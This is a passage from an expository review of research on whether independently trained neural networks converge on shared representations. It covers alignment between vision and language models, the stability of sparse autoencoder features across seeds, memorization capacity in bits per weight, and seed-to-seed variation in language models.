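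### Re-tests with better baselines and more data

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated layers, and these scores rise with the layers' width. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

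To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and kept only the part of each score above what shuffled data typically produced. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which measures overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the inputs are, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, so whether overall similarity converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

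How much networks agree about neighbours depends on the number of inputs. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the image–text score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. The image–text score remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

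Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend, in which better language models agree more with vision models, no longer holds for recent language models when ability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a broad knowledge test was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics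 test. The highest agreement scores between an image model and a text model were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

The two studies are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, which mostly detects broad categories. Better language models may share more of those categories with vision models without agreeing on finer distinctions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while Koepke and colleagues see no evidence of convergence to a single shared representation. Much of this dispute is about how much similarity should count as convergence. Two networks trained on the same kind of data agree much more closely, though still far from completely.

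### Features that recur across seeds

Researchers often extract features from a network's activity by training a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns and reconstructs the activity from a few of them at a time. If a network had one true set of features, training the autoencoder again should recover the same patterns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training dictionaries on the same model and the same data, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired up the features of two dictionaries and counted a feature as shared if both the pattern that activates it and the pattern it adds to the reconstruction were similar enough to its partner's. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 percent of the features were shared. For the larger Llama 3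 8B, only 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared.

Even with nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Shared features were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had good explanations. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words. A feature can therefore be easy to understand even if another run of the same method would not have produced it.

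The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. An older type of dictionary, based on ReLU, was more stable than the newer type behind the figures above. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features mattered little, but they reflected groups of directions that did recur. Similarly, two maps can cover the same flat field with different axes, one pair pointing north and east and the other northeast and northwest. Separate dictionaries can likewise recover the same part of a network's activity but divide it differently.

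### Similar representations and different mechanisms

The two small networks that compute the absolute value of x show why similar representations don't establish a shared mechanism. For inputs between −10 and 10, the hidden neurons of the first output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), while those of the second output 10 − x and ReLU(x). Since

10 − x = 10 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

each layer is a reversible linear mixture of the other, plus a constant. The CCA distance between them is exactly 0. Yet one network splits the work by sign and the other doesn't, and switching off a neuron has different effects in each.

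CCA ignores such mixtures by design, so it can compare networks whose neurons don't line up. A measure that took account of individual neurons would distinguish these two networks, but it would also treat two networks with reordered neurons as different. Any measure of this kind also compares only what layers contain. Like the probes on memorizing networks, it doesn't show whether later layers use that content or how earlier layers produced it. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that neuroscientists face the same problem, since two systems can have correlated representations without performing corresponding computations.

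Similarity is still evidence about mechanism under some conditions. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, requiring robustness to random weight changes left little freedom to vary the representations and made them specific to the task. If training also favours such robust solutions in larger networks, separately trained networks would be more likely to develop similar representations.

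Independently trained networks could all learn the same mechanism without that mechanism being readable. Suppose every training run on CIFAR-10 ended with the same million weights, apart from the order of the neurons. Every network would then recognize frogs in the same way, so a person who understood one would understand them all. But if the networks recognized frogs by combining thousands of partial clues, the mechanism would still be unreadable, and retraining would only reproduce it.

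## Whether the argument covers large language models

The theorems and most of the experiments described so far concern networks that fit a fixed set of examples exactly, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Large language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text from its context, the tokens before it. Each token acts as the label for its context. Pretraining supplies far more labels than an image collection does, and probably no setting of the weights predicts all of them with certainty.

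### How many tokens there are for each weight

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models with public weights and training data. The largest has 379.167 billion weights, and its pretraining used 15.10 trillion tokens:

15,100 billion / 379.167 billion ≈ 40 tokens per weight

This model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 24 billion of its weights for any one token, but the ratio includes all its weights because training adjusts them all. The table also includes figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and figures for Qwen 3 from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026).

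| Model | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 |
| K2-Horizon, 32B | 34.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 630 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |

Even if each token counts as only one equation, p − kn for the largest K2-Horizon model is about 0.4 trillion minus 15 trillion. When p − kn is negative, typically no setting of the weights satisfies every equation.

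The ratio of training tokens to parameters doesn't by itself settle whether the argument covers large language models. To predict the right token, a model only has to give it the highest score, and heavily pruned image networks labelled nearly all their training images correctly with one weight for every ten images. Tokens also aren't independent, and text that follows patterns imposes fewer separate conditions than its length suggests. About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens are synthetic, many of them written by other language models.

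### Why the loss stays above zero

The same context can have several continuations. Suppose "The capital of France is" appears four times in the training text, followed three times by "Paris" and once by "home". No network can give both continuations a probability of 1. The lowest possible average loss over these four predictions is 0.56 nats, which a network reaches by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.75 and "home" 0.25.

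Hardly any context of even a few hundred tokens would appear twice in pretraining text, and the K2-Horizon models pretrained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. A large enough network could memorize what follows each context, but pretraining gives it little opportunity because it repeats the text so few times. Image networks, by comparison, often train on each image a hundred times or more. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the open OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights made one pass through their pretraining text, while the 13-billion model made 1.2 passes and the 32-billion model made 1.5. During a single pass, the loss on each batch measures how well the network predicts text it has not yet trained on.

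The largest K2-Horizon model was far from fitting its pretraining data perfectly. Its loss averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 pretraining steps. If that loss was computed with natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 38 percent.

### How much a language model can memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the random-label test for language models. They trained small transformers, most with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a model could predict the sequences only by memorizing them.

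The study measured memorization in bits. A token drawn from 2,048 equally likely possibilities carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, specifying each token takes only one bit. The sequence then takes 64 bits to specify, and the model has stored the other 640.

Models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 complete sequences. Given twice as many sequences, it could store only half of each on average, so its loss had to stay above zero.

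Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Measured capacity also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels on its own transformers and measured about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. Filling a model also takes many passes through the data, and one model trained on 8 million sequences had still not reached its capacity after about 256 passes.

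These figures show roughly what a perfect fit to pretraining text would require. A loss of 0.98 is about 1.4 bits per token, so the largest K2-Horizon model would have to store about 21 trillion more bits to predict all 15.1 trillion tokens with certainty. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is about 1.4 trillion bits. Even its weight files, at 758 gigabytes, contain only 6.1 trillion bits. Memorization could therefore account for only a small part of the 21 trillion bits, and the rest would have to come from patterns in the text that the model has not yet learned. This estimate assumes that the capacity per weight, which was measured on small models, is the same for a model many thousands of times larger.

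Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text. They separated what a model had stored about particular passages from what it had learned about the language in general, using a model trained on much more text as the reference. As the training set's size in bits approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the data exceeded the capacity, they improved again, which is the double descent curve. One explanation they offer is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

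Morris and colleagues also gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether the models completed the passages word for word. Models trained on very small sets completed all of them, but models trained on large sets completed training passages barely more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from text that was easy to predict. The training data had no duplicates, so this result doesn't cover passages that appear many times in ordinary training data, such as famous speeches.

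### Symmetries and small fine-tuning sets

Some of the freedom in the weights remains no matter how much data the model is trained on. In the feed-forward layers of the K2-Horizon models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through the activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. Doubling the weights of the sum that skips the activation function and halving the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible text. The 32B model has 64 layers with 26,624 of these neurons each, so this rescaling alone gives every solution about 1.7 million dimensions of equivalent weight settings.

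Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller and more specialized set of texts, can be overparameterized in the strict sense. A model with 7 billion weights that is fine-tuned on 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each has more than 23,000 weights per fine-tuning token. If any weight settings rank every correct token first, they fill a region with all 7 billion dimensions, as with image labels. Moving the weights in most directions within that region changes how the model responds to other prompts.

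A language model can fit data perfectly even when training can move its weights in relatively few directions. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), training could move the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, only within a randomly chosen space of 1,000 dimensions. The pretrained network still memorized random orderings of bytes perfectly, in fewer than 1,000 passes. A network with random initial weights could not do this efficiently with only 1,000 dimensions, so how easily training found a perfect fit depended on what the network had already learned.

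Some fine-tuning sets are large, however. The largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, slightly less than one per weight. The 7B model used 250 billion, or about 28 per weight. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion for the later training of the Olmo 3 family, more than six per weight for its 7-billion-weight model. Whether the equation count applies to a fine-tuned model therefore depends on the dataset.

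### Repeated runs with different seeds

Training data can also leave a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs loosely constrained, even when there are more data points than weights. Suppose a line f(x) = ux + v is fitted to thousands of noisy points, all with x between −0.1 and 0.1. One line fits best, but changing its slope by 1 moves its outputs by at most 0.1 on the training inputs and by 100 at x = 100. Many lines therefore fit almost equally well but disagree far from the data. Pretraining text also covers a tiny part of the possible inputs. The vocabulary of the larger K2-Horizon models allows about 10^108 sequences of 20 tokens.

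Researchers test whether pretraining leaves language models with this kind of freedom by training the same model several times with different random seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provided 25 versions of BERT, an early model that learns to fill in missing words. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that predict the next token, with ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used about 300 billion tokens, or more than 700 per weight even at the largest size.

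Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two of the 410-million-weight runs, which also had sudden jumps in their training loss. Individual answers varied much more. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions on which two runs agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. With four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions.

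These models therefore computed different functions, although they had far fewer weights than training tokens. Part of the difference may come from the training text, because the seed also changed how the software cut documents into sequences. The models were also small and often wrong, and more accurate models could differ less on the same tests. Ten runs of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 exist, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the intermediate versions of those runs are not public.

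The runs were more alike in the information probes could extract from them. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and the topic of a text. The probes did about equally well on every seed, and their scores improved at about the same points in training. As with other probing results, this doesn't show that the runs used the information in the same way.

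### Training many times on the same text

Pretraining could move closer to the overparameterized case. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent. To study training when text is scarce, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, so the largest model had seven weights for every token.

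With the usual settings, training for too many passes over the data worsened predictions on new text, and the 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than one with 600 million. Memorization is a plausible reason. The models' loss on new text was roughly 5 bits per token, or about 1 billion bits for the whole training set. At 3.6 bits per weight, a 300-million-weight model could just about store that, and the largest model could store about five times as much.

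Kim and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual amount, prevented the decline. Larger models then consistently predicted better with 8 or 16 passes, depending on the model. As in the image experiments, extra weights helped when training favored some solutions strongly enough over others. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense ones, which may be partly because they have more weights. The largest mixture-of-experts model in that study has 8.5 billion weights, while the dense model that uses about as many per token has 1 billion.

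Kim and colleagues also trained several models that differed only in their seeds and averaged their outputs. They estimated that a single model's loss on this text could never fall below 3.43, however large the model. Averaging three models with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss than that, so the runs must have learned different functions from the same text.

They then trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate a group of eight models, and it kept 83 percent of the group's improvement over the best single model of that size. So some setting of those 300 million weights predicts better than the settings found by training directly on the 200 million tokens.

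### What the counts establish

Counting equations can show that a language model has infinitely many perfect fits only when the training data imposes fewer conditions than the model has weights. This is true of a small fine-tuning set, so if the model can fit that set at all, infinitely many weight settings fit it perfectly. Symmetry separately gives any language model infinitely many equivalent weight settings. Neither argument shows that the pretraining text has many perfect fits, and the capacity measurements suggest that it has none.

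Having more data than weights doesn't guarantee a unique function either. The model f(x) = cos(ax) has one weight, a. If the training inputs are whole numbers, a = 1 and a = 1 + 2π give identical outputs on any number of them. But at x = 0.5, they give 0.88 and −0.88.

Claims about how much separately pretrained models differ in behaviour need evidence from repeated training runs, and the public runs mostly involve small models. Claims about their internal mechanisms need experiments that change the network's internal signals. Capacity measurements make it unlikely that a large language model is a lookup table of its whole training text, so it probably uses regularities that many passages share. Those regularities could be grammatical rules that a person can state, or millions of overlapping statistics about which words tend to occur together.
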